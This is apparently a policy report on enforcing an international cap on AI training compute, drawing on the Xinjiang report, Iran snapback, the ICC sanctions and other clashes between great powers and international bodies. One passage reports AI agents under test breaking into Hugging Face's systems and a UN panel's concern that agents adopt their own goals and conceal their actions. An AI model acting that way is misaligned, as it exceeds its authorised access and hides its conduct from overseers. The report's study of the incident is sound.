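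The UN came under more open pressure over its report on Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September 2021 that her office was finalising its assessment. China urged her not to release it, and she said about 40 governments had signed a letter asking the same. Other governments and human rights groups pressed her to publish. She released it on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended.

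The office had not investigated freely in Xinjiang. It relied on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images, and interviews with 40 people who had direct knowledge. It concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China rejected the report as disinformation and published a long reply alongside it.

In October 2022 Western governments asked the Human Rights Council only to hold a debate on the report. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China voted no, but the motion would have failed without its vote. Indonesia, which also voted no, argued that a debate without China's consent would not bring meaningful progress. A government can hold that view and still believe every interview in the report. An AI secretariat could likewise convince most of the board and still lose the vote, and in that case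 better evidence would not help much.

An AI treaty could protect its Director General from pressure by providing for a single long term. When Bachelet released her report, she had already announced that she would not seek a second term, so China could no longer threaten her reappointment. The IAEA Board, by contrast, can reappoint its head, and the accused state may have a vote on the Board. The treaty would also need to protect the Director General from early dismissal, since OPCW members removed their first Director-General mid-term in 2002 at American insistence. A budget fixed several years ahead would reduce the temptation that the World Bank's leaders faced.

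### Who could judge evidence about AI?

Many of the people best able to interpret a large training run work for companies in the United States or China. An American expert who cleared an American company would look partial, and so would a Chinese expert who accused it. The accused state may also be able to reject individual inspectors. States have this power over IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used it to bar several of the most experienced ones.

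Much of the work in the data-centre case would not require rare expertise. Engineers from Brazil or Kenya could count chips, check power records and repeat the arithmetic. It would be harder to determine whether the company trained one model or two, which depends partly on whether the second run started from the weights the first had produced. British, Canadian, French or South Korean researchers could probably answer that if they had access to both models. Teams of mixed nationality would make the answer more convincing, particularly if American and Chinese members had to publish any disagreement.

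The UN already has an international group of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara. They include two Americans and members from China, as well as nominees from Russia, Iran and Israel on the list published by IISD.

The panel has shown that it will examine an American company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September, the panel had published an assessment, which the United Nations summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal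 their actions.

Two months is very fast compared with the IAEA or ICAO. But the panel was explaining an incident that OpenAI had acknowledged, and it did not have to decide whether the United States had broken a promise. Its job is to synthesise existing research, and it has no inspectors or right to enter a data centre. It presumably depended on OpenAI and outside investigators such as METR, an American non-profit, for the facts of the incident. In a contested case, the accused government could stop such sources from cooperating.

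The panel's standing is also uncertain. The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of its members, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*. Tech Policy Press argues that the panel has not established its independence from industry or governments, since member states appoint its experts and its reports follow a political calendar it does not control. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments' desire for assessments that reflect political realities needs to be balanced with scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

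The UN is also unlikely to fund an inspectorate, because it cut its regular budget for 2026 after the United States and other members fell behind on their dues. The panel could help at lower cost by answering technical questions before anyone is accused. It could publish a normal range for chip efficiency, specify which operations count towards a cap, and define when two runs count as one. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

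National AI institutes have more practical experience, because their staff test advanced models. Britain's is the best funded, with about £66 million a year in 2025, while the American one had about $10 million. China's, founded in 2025, is mainly a network of existing organisations. The institutes usually depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and each answers to its own government or to organisations close to it.

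National AI institutes are poor judges of a rival country's models. In September 2025, the American institute published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The US Commerce Secretary promoted it as proof of American dominance, so Beijing had an obvious reason to dismiss the results even if the tests were sound.

Several institutes working separately would be more credible. The OPCW sends samples to approved laboratories in different countries and includes control samples to catch mistakes. An AI secretariat could mix the records in question with records from legal training runs and send the same set to institutes in, say, Britain, Singapore and India, without identifying the suspect. If all three identified the same run as illegal, the accused state would have to explain why three governments' experts had made the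 same mistake.

Chemical samples can travel in sealed containers, although US law forbids them to leave US territory. A government might similarly forbid training records to leave its territory. The institutes would then have to send people to a secure site in the accused country, where its officials would know who they were. Their governments would also have to accept the risk of losing access to American or Chinese models if their experts reached a conclusion the accused country disliked.

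## What can follow a finding when the accused state holds a veto?

The UN Security Council cannot penalise the United States, China or Russia without that state's consent, because each can veto any binding measure. A finding against one of them can still have consequences, but they must come from penalties that the treaty sets in advance or from other states acting on their own. The United States and China would most easily accept a rule that released one of them from its limits if the other was found in noncompliance, but that rule would also do the most damage to the cap.

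### What happens to a referral

A referral is only a report, and the Council's 15 members have no duty to act on it. Any of them can ask for a meeting. If another member objects, they vote on the agenda. This is a procedural matter under Article 27 of the UN Charter, so nine votes are enough and an accused great power can't veto a discussion of its case. In June 2026, Russia and China tried to stop a Council meeting on Iran and lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

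The veto matters at the next stage. For all other decisions, Article 27(3) requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", although in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. Binding penalties such as trade bans and asset freezes fall under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. In the data-centre case, the accused state could veto a ban on chip sales to it even if the other 14 governments voted for the ban.

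Article 27(3) also says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". This rule binds permanent members too, but it covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and one similar provision on regional organisations. Under Chapter VI the Council can investigate and recommend, but it cannot impose penalties. A permanent member could therefore follow this rule by abstaining when the Council votes on urging it to open its training logs, and still veto sanctions if it refuses to open them.

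Few governments have abstained from Security Council votes on their own disputes. Britain did so in 1947, during votes on its dispute with Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel. Argentina did the same in 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, and lawyers usually cite this as one of the last clear examples. States avoid the abstention rule by denying that they are parties, or by calling the matter a "situation" rather than a "dispute". The United States did not abstain when the Council voted on its dispute with Nicaragua in 1986. When Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway's ambassador said that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

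### What the Council has done about Iran

Iran has no veto, but Russia and China have used theirs on its behalf. After the IAEA Board first reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. None of the five permanent members vetoed the sanctions.

The referral of 9 September 2026 has produced much less. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to revive the Council's Iran sanctions committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed a US draft that would have extended the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, which investigates sanctions breaches. The draft received 11 votes in favour, with 2 abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China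 veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

The Council met on 27 October, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran at the meeting for immediate access to its nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic. By early December the Council had imposed no new penalty.

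### Snapback, step by step

In 2015 the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal found a way to stop a future veto from protecting Iran. Security Council resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions but included a procedure, known as snapback, that would restore them automatically unless a new vote stopped it. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text, which sets out these steps:

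1. A state that took part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can prevent this by reporting that the problem is solved.

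The Security Council normally votes on whether to impose sanctions, so Russia can block them with its veto. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, so the United States, Britain or France can restore them with a veto, and Russia can't use its own veto to protect Iran. The WTO's reverse consensus works on a similar principle.

Snapback still depends on other states accepting that it was properly triggered. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

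Britain, France and Germany had a much better claim when they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, because they had never left the nuclear deal. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief received 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China failed to win a six-month extension. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September and put the committee's sanctions list back online.

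Russia and China have never accepted the snapback. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no ..." according to RFE/RL (2025), a US-funded broadcaster. Both countries say the Europeans had no right to start the process and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have done a lot to stop the UN from monitoring them. The sanctions committee adopts its reports by consensus. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, says in *Iran* (2026) that opposition from Russia and China blocked eight nominees for the panel of experts, an American update to the sanctions list and the committee's own report. The dispute also spread to the Council's other committees. By August 2026, Council members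 had gone eight months without agreeing on who should lead any of them, the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, told RFE/RL in 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts. Snapback has failed that test, but the test seems too strict. Security Council Report notes that the committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze in about eight months, and nobody would request an exemption if they thought the sanctions had no effect. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days. Turkey, which borders Iran and buys its gas, froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list.

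Governments can also replace a lost panel. Kenyon (2026) recounts in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea in 2024, after the panel documented Russia's own breaches. Eleven countries then set up a monitoring team outside the Council. Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States began pushing for a new multilateral body on Iran within two weeks of the September veto.

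Snapback is fast enough to matter for AI, since its 30-day process takes about as long as the 29-day training run in the earlier example. But Russia and China agreed to it for use against Iran, and under paragraph 27 of the resolution, the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. A version for AI would need the United States and China to vote in advance for sanctions that could be used against themselves.

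The trigger for sanctions would have to change too. Under resolution 2231, a complaint is enough, without a finding from the IAEA. If an AI treaty copied that rule, either the United States or China could accuse the other, veto the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, and so penalise the other on its own judgement alone. Neither would accept that rule unless the board had to make a finding first, and the accused state would then concentrate on defeating the finding.

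### What the General Assembly can do

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, adopted in November 1950, lets it take up a threat to peace when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including sanctions, but cannot order any state to take them.

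In February 1951 the UN General Assembly found that the government in Beijing had "itself engaged in aggression in Korea", and in May it recommended an arms embargo. This is probably the closest the UN has come to attaching a penalty to a finding against a great power. But Beijing did not hold China's UN seat at the time, and the United States had already cut off its own trade with China.

Two cases in 1956 are more useful because both involved permanent members. Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, so the Assembly met and called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Both countries stopped fighting within a week and left by the end of the year. The Assembly also condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. The outcomes differed mostly because Britain needed American money. The pound was in trouble, and Washington withheld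 help until Britain agreed to withdraw. No country had comparable leverage over Moscow.

The Assembly could make pressure on an AI power more legitimate, but others would have to apply it. While China is exposed to American export controls, it is hard to name a country that could pressure the United States the way Washington pressured Britain over Suez in 1956.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. It debated the veto over the Iran panel on 1 October 2026. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China blamed the United States for abandoning the nuclear deal and bombing Iran, while the European Union defended the panel. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". The debate produces a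 summary for the Council but does not override the veto. A government that vetoed penalties for its own training run would face criticism from other states, but this is unlikely to change its mind about a valuable model.

### Penalties inside the organisation

An organisation can also take votes, seats or benefits away from a member without asking the Security Council. The UN is a poor model for this because its Charter allows the General Assembly to suspend or expel a member only if the Council recommends it.

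Article 19 of the Charter sets one penalty that needs no such recommendation. A member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union should have lost its vote in 1964, because it had refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it considered illegal. The United States demanded that the rule apply. The other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave, so they conducted almost the whole session without formal votes, and the United States dropped its demand in August 1965. The IAEA's similar rule took effect without dispute when a Board member fell behind on its dues in 2026. An automatic penalty evidently still needs somebody willing to apply it to a strong state.

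Member states have found it easier to deprive a great power of an elected seat. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election. These losses were embarrassing but did not change Russia's conduct in Ukraine. An AI treaty that guaranteed seats to the United States and China would also have to specify whether a finding of noncompliance suspends a state from its seat.

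Losing a benefit can have more effect. When the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch found against Greece in April 2008, Greece lost access to international emissions trading. It fixed its system for counting emissions and regained access in November. The protocol also required a country that exceeded its emissions target to make up the excess, plus a 30% penalty, out of its next allowance.

An AI treaty could copy that formula. The run in the data-centre case exceeded the cap by about 0.24 × 10^27 FLOP. Deducting that excess plus 30%, or roughly 0.32 × 10^27, would limit the state's next large model to about 0.68 × 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could apply the lower limit without help from any other government. But the state would keep the illegal model in the meantime, and it might well accept a smaller successor in exchange.

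### Countermeasures by other states

International law generally allows a state harmed by a breach to respond by suspending some of its obligations to the violator. The response must be proportionate and not involve force. In the WTO, arbitrators authorise the response, and the losing state cannot block it.

The dispute over the American tax break for exporters shows how trade penalties can work. Arbitrators allowed the European Union to impose penalties of about $4 billion a year. In March 2004 it imposed an extra 5% duty on selected American goods, which it raised by one percentage point every month. Congress repealed the tax break that October. After its gambling case, Antigua received permission to impose penalties of $21 million a year, including by suspending American copyrights, but it has not suspended them.

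Arbitrators can estimate what a tariff costs a foreign exporter, but it is much harder to say which states an illegal training run has injured, or by how much. A treaty could avoid the question by declaring every party injured and listing the permitted responses in advance. With a fixed list, a small state also wouldn't have to devise its own penalty against a country it depends on.

### Which penalties would Washington and Beijing sign?

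An automatic cut in chip supplies would affect the two countries very differently. The United States already has export controls on China, so it would first have to ease them, then restore them if the board found against China. The Iran deal similarly offered sanctions relief in return for compliance, with a threat to withdraw it. China might well like those terms, but the United States would be giving up an advantage it now holds without a treaty.

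A similar penalty against the United States would mostly depend on Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or on the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both governments rely on American military protection, so neither is likely to promise an embargo. China could withhold rare earths instead. A treaty could therefore have each country promise to supply the other but leave it free to stop if the other is found in noncompliance. Both might accept this if each thought the other was more likely to cheat. But each government can already restrict these exports without a finding, so the treaty would work only if it made each give up that freedom while the other complied.

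Release from the cap would be easier to agree on, because the two governments probably already have most of the right to it. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one side may suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other. A party to a larger treaty may suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes the position of everyone else, and lawyers commonly cite disarmament treaties as the example. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. In February 2019 it used this right to suspend its obligations under the INF Treaty, six months before its withdrawal took effect.

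But this penalty undermines the treaty's purpose. If the cap exists because models above 10^27 FLOP are dangerous, allowing a second country to build one adds to the danger. A government that wanted to escape the cap would also have a motive to seek a finding against its rival.

A limited release would do less damage, and the London Naval Treaty of 1936 offers a precedent. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let its members raise the cap if an outsider built larger ships. Japan refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the cap to 45,000 tons but did not abandon it. In the data-centre case, the other side could be allowed to train one model of up to 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP, the size of the illegal run, and would lose that right if the violator proved it had deleted its own model. This is probably the harshest automatic penalty that both governments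 would agree to.

### Is a finding without penalties empty?

There is a good case that a finding changes little when the accused state can veto enforcement. Russia still holds the Zaporizhzhia plant after a series of critical resolutions, and China still controls Scarborough Shoal. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only about 40 imposed sanctions. A vote condemning a state doesn't usually make governments that depend on that state willing to punish it.

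The opposing argument is that a finding makes action easier for governments that already want to act. A state that imposes countermeasures on its own judgement breaks the law itself if there was no breach, and a finding by an authorised body removes much of that risk. It also helps ministers explain to their own companies why they must stop selling to a large customer. The return of UN sanctions on Iran is decent evidence for this, since Turkey followed the UN list despite having little wish to lead a campaign against its neighbour. However, Turkey was responding to restored sanctions, which it regarded as binding, and a finding alone would have given it less reason to act.

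Other states can also use a finding to justify far more than the voters intended. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its duty to disarm. France, Russia and China insisted that this did not authorise war. Four months later Britain's attorney general argued that Iraq's breach had revived a 1990 authorisation to use force, and the invasion went ahead without another vote. Members of an AI board would remember that case when considering a finding against a nuclear-armed state, particularly if the treaty contained something like MIRI's Protective Actions. Some would be more willing to vote yes if the treaty listed what a finding permits and ruled out force.

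If the United States or China broke the cap, the other would probably respond whatever the board decided. A finding would do more to justify action by most other countries. Governments such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain but would hesitate to act on a rival's accusation alone. Their help could make American controls on China much harder to evade. If the finding were against Washington, they would have legal justification to act but would still depend on the United States for their defence.

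## How do great powers retaliate against international bodies?

Great powers have retaliated by sanctioning a body's officials, withholding its money, removing or blocking the people who run it, and leaving. The United States has done all four. Russia has withheld dues and prosecuted judges, while China has mostly refused access and put economic pressure on governments that criticised it. Retaliation has rarely shut a body down, but in most of the cases below the state got much of what it wanted.

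| Body and state | What provoked the state | Had the state joined the body? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court, United States, since 2020 | Investigation of Americans, later warrants for Israeli leaders | No | Court still working, with sanctions on the whole institution due in April 2027 |
| UN, United States, 1985 | Small contributors could outvote it on spending | Yes | Near-veto over the budget |
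| Council of Europe, Russia, 2017 | Loss of voting rights over Crimea | Yes | Voting rights restored in 2019 |
| OPCW, United States, 2002 | Director-General's dealings with Iraq | Yes | Director-General removed |
| WTO Appellate Body, United States, since 2017 | Rulings that it said went beyond the treaties | Yes | No new appeals heard since December 2019 |
| IAEA, United States, 1982 | Rejection of Israel's credentials | Yes | Israel's membership confirmed |
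| UNESCO, United States, since 2011 | Admission of Palestine | Yes | Palestine still a member |
| World Health Organization (WHO), China, 2021 | Plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan | Yes, but without a duty to admit inspectors | No audit |

Only the criminal court faced retaliation from a state that had not consented to its authority. Member states have less need for sanctions because they can use their dues and votes to put pressure on a body from inside.

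### Sanctions on officials

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, China and Russia are not among its 125 member states, but the court can prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants the court to have power only over citizens of member states.

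Afghanistan is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and in March 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation there that covered American troops and intelligence officers as well as the Taliban. The first Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor and one of her colleagues that September. President Joe Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021.

The second round has gone much further. In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. Trump cited the warrants when he signed a new sanctions order in February 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *US sanctions International Criminal Court president, top lawyer* (2026). On 18 August 2026 his administration sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer. With those two, it had sanctioned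 nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and one other member of the prosecution staff, according to Corder's *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026).

The US Treasury puts each person on a list, which freezes any US assets they have and bars Americans from dealing with them. Few judges in The Hague keep much money in America, so most of the harm comes through companies elsewhere. The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* explains that almost all banks that operate internationally have close ties to the US financial system. A bank would usually rather lose one customer than those ties. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that an American website had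 cancelled his booking at a French hotel.

The sanctions also disrupt the court's work. Investigators need bank services to pay for flights, interpreters and witness protection. American lawyers at the court could face prosecution at home for helping a sanctioned prosecutor. In May 2025 AP reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court had already built its online evidence-submission system on Microsoft's cloud.

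On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from US financial services, technology companies and dollars, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. They take full effect on 7 April 2027. Until then, temporary licences cover matters such as telecommunications, office software and pensions, according to the sanctions blog post *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). Newsday reported that staff had feared such a measure would leave the court unable to pay them, support protected witnesses or even keep operating.

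By August the US government had also moved from disputing particular cases to condemning the whole institution, as the legal website Just Security noted, so a court would not satisfy its objection by dropping a case.

It is hard to tell whether the sanctions have changed the court's decisions. On 12 November 2026, about a month after the sanctions on the whole court, its judges ended the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have reached Americans. They cited "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence but did not elaborate, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026). The timing looks suspicious, but *ICC judges close Afghanistan investigation covering alleged US war crimes* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Khan had already given the American part low priority in September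 2021, after Biden had lifted the first sanctions. The prosecution has appealed against the judges' decision, and the warrants that provoked the second round of sanctions still stand.

The court has tried to keep working. It paid some salaries early, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, and decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product. Three judges sued the Trump administration in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other groups filed their own lawsuit in August. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that the member states moved their annual meeting from UN headquarters in New York to The Hague and shortened it from 11 days to 8. American visa restrictions would have kept some participants out of New York.

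At that meeting, on 7 December, the members unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to 11 states to seek an end to the sanctions. They did not adopt the American demands, and the group cannot take decisions for the other members, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). But several diplomats have said in private that the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified", van den Berg reports. Washington has also urged members to leave. Venezuela and Chad announced in the summer that they would, bringing the number of announced departures to five in a year, but Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had announced theirs before that campaign began.

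Russia has also retaliated against the ICC. It opened criminal cases against ICC officials after the judges issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023, and a Moscow court later convicted Khan and several judges in their absence. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly demanded that the court "not abuse its jurisdiction" and called the immunity of officials paramount, according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026).

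That declaration is a bad sign for an AI inspectorate, which might hope that one AI power would defend it when it accused the other. The United States and China compete in AI, but they could still agree that no inspector should have too much power over either. But a state that had ratified an AI treaty could not say it had never accepted the board's authority, so it would more likely accuse the board of exceeding its mandate.

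A great power can easily sanction nine judges, but sanctioning 20 governments that vote for a finding on a board is much harder. It could still sanction the Director General and the inspectors. To protect the inspectors, the secretariat could publish its reports without their names, as long as the accused state could still question their methods.

### Withholding money

The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and about a quarter of the IAEA's. Congress has often used such payments to change how an organisation works. In 1985 it objected that countries paying very little could outvote the United States on UN spending. It decided to pay only 20% of the budget, instead of the 25% the United States then owed, unless the UN weighted budget votes by contribution.

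The UN ran short of cash. In December 1986 the General Assembly kept equal votes for all members but agreed that a committee would seek consensus on the size of the budget, which gave the United States a near-veto over it. In 1999 Congress offered $926 million in back payments on conditions that included a lower American share of the budget. The other members lowered that share to 22% the following year.

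The present arrears are larger. In early February 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, more than 95% of the total owed by all members, and further sums for peacekeeping. Secretary-General António Guterres had just warned of "imminent financial collapse". The 2026 budget had already cut about 2,900 posts. The shortfall is only partly retaliation, since the Trump administration objects to much of what the UN does rather than to one decision, and other members also pay late.

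A state can withhold money from an international body without announcing that it is a punishment. The United States normally pays its dues late in the year because of its own budget calendar, so a payment delayed as punishment can look routine. A member loses its vote only when it falls two years behind, so a state can stop paying for most of two years, send a small sum before the deadline and keep its vote.

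If the United States stopped paying the IAEA after an unwelcome report, the agency would soon have to cut inspections in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute. Its reserve for late payments has long stood at about €15 million, enough for roughly two weeks of regular spending.

Russia got results by withholding a much smaller share of an organisation's budget. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, whose court hears complaints against its members. Its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' voting rights in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. In June 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues of about €33 million a year, roughly 7% of the budget. The assembly restored the delegates' voting rights in June 2019, although Russia still held Crimea, and Russia resumed paying.

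Besides money, supporters of the compromise wanted Russians to keep their right to complain to the court, which they would have lost if Russia had left. An AI board could face a similar choice. If it penalised an accused state, it might lose both the state's dues and access to the data centres for its inspectors.

### Removing officials and blocking appointments

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW. In May 2000 its members reappointed him unanimously, a year before his first term ended. He then encouraged Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was making its case against Saddam Hussein.

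The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement and of starting initiatives without consulting members. Bustani said Washington wanted him out because inspections would have weakened the argument for war with Iraq. He also said that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, gave him 24 hours to resign and mentioned his children. Bolton denied threatening him. Other members also had complaints about Bustani's management, so Iraq may not explain every vote against him.

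In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, but failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where it needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, and threatened to withhold its contribution, which was 22% of the budget. On 22 April the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

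The OPCW kept its American funding but lost some of its independence. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful, because the head of an international organisation must be free from that kind of pressure. It awarded him €50,000 in damages and his pay for the rest of his term. By then another Director-General had been in office for almost a year.

Counting only the votes cast helps a board reach a finding when many governments abstain, but here the same rule helped the United States dismiss the person who would report to the board. If dismissal had required two-thirds of all 145 members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, twice as many as it won. An AI treaty could count only the votes cast when a board makes a finding, but require two-thirds of all members for a dismissal.

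The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it could no longer hear appeals. WTO members appoint the body's judges by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, and openly cited rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The body has seven seats and needs three judges for each appeal. As terms ran out, the number of judges fell to one in December 2019 and to none a year later.

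American officials said the judges had created obligations that governments never agreed to, missed the 90-day deadline for rulings and stayed on cases after their terms ended. Some other members accepted parts of this criticism. In 2019 a New Zealand ambassador, David Walker, drafted changes in response, but the United States said they did not address the causes of these problems. The Biden administration kept the block in place.

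Every WTO member is worse off, because a losing state can file an appeal that nobody will hear. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others set up a substitute appeals process under a WTO rule that allows arbitration. Japan and Britain joined later. It binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

Blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body was the easiest form of retaliation in this section. It broke no rule and cost the United States nothing in dues, and after the first judge, the United States did not have to single out another by name. Judges at the International Court of Justice stay in office until their successors take over, which protects that court from the same tactic. If the Appellate Body had this rule, it would probably still be hearing appeals, though with judges whose terms had ended long ago.

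### Suspending participation and leaving

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in June 1981. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 1982, a proposal to suspend Israel failed to get the required two-thirds majority. Supporters of the proposal then challenged the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority, and won by 41 votes to 39. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation, withheld its dues and began reviewing whether to remain a member.

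The IAEA depended on the United States for money, technology and experts. In early 1983 its Director General, Hans Blix, certified that Israel was still a full member, and the United States returned after a break of about five months. An AI body should expect similar treatment over decisions that concern an ally, since neither this vote nor the ICC's 2024 warrants were about American conduct.

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, held out much longer. When it admitted Palestine in October 2011, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions, American laws from the early 1990s automatically ended US funding, which then made up 22% of its regular budget. UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and asked other members for emergency donations. The United States left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Al-Monitor reports that Washington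 again cited Palestine's membership.

Palestine is still a member of UNESCO. By 2025 the organization had raised enough money elsewhere that the US contribution made up only about 8% of its total resources. The automatic funding cutoff may have weakened the US position, because the government could not offer to restore the money in exchange for a smaller concession.

The WHO lost more when the United States withdrew. Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and what he called its failure to show independence from other governments, particularly China's. The exit took effect a year later, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and cut nearly a quarter of its jobs. Its remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%,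 and China promised $500 million over five years.

A promise like China's could create a problem for an AI inspectorate. If the United States stopped paying after a finding against it and China filled the gap, the inspectorate would survive, but Washington would have much better grounds for calling it a tool of China. Money from middle powers would be safer, even if there was less of it.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 more international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The list includes the UN climate convention and its scientific panel, but not the IAEA, which is useful to the United States in its dispute with Iran. The order described the organisations as contrary to American interests. Most of them had not ruled on anything the United States had done, so the list is weak evidence about retaliation. It does show how easily a president can withdraw,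 since one signature was enough to leave bodies that American governments had spent decades helping to build.

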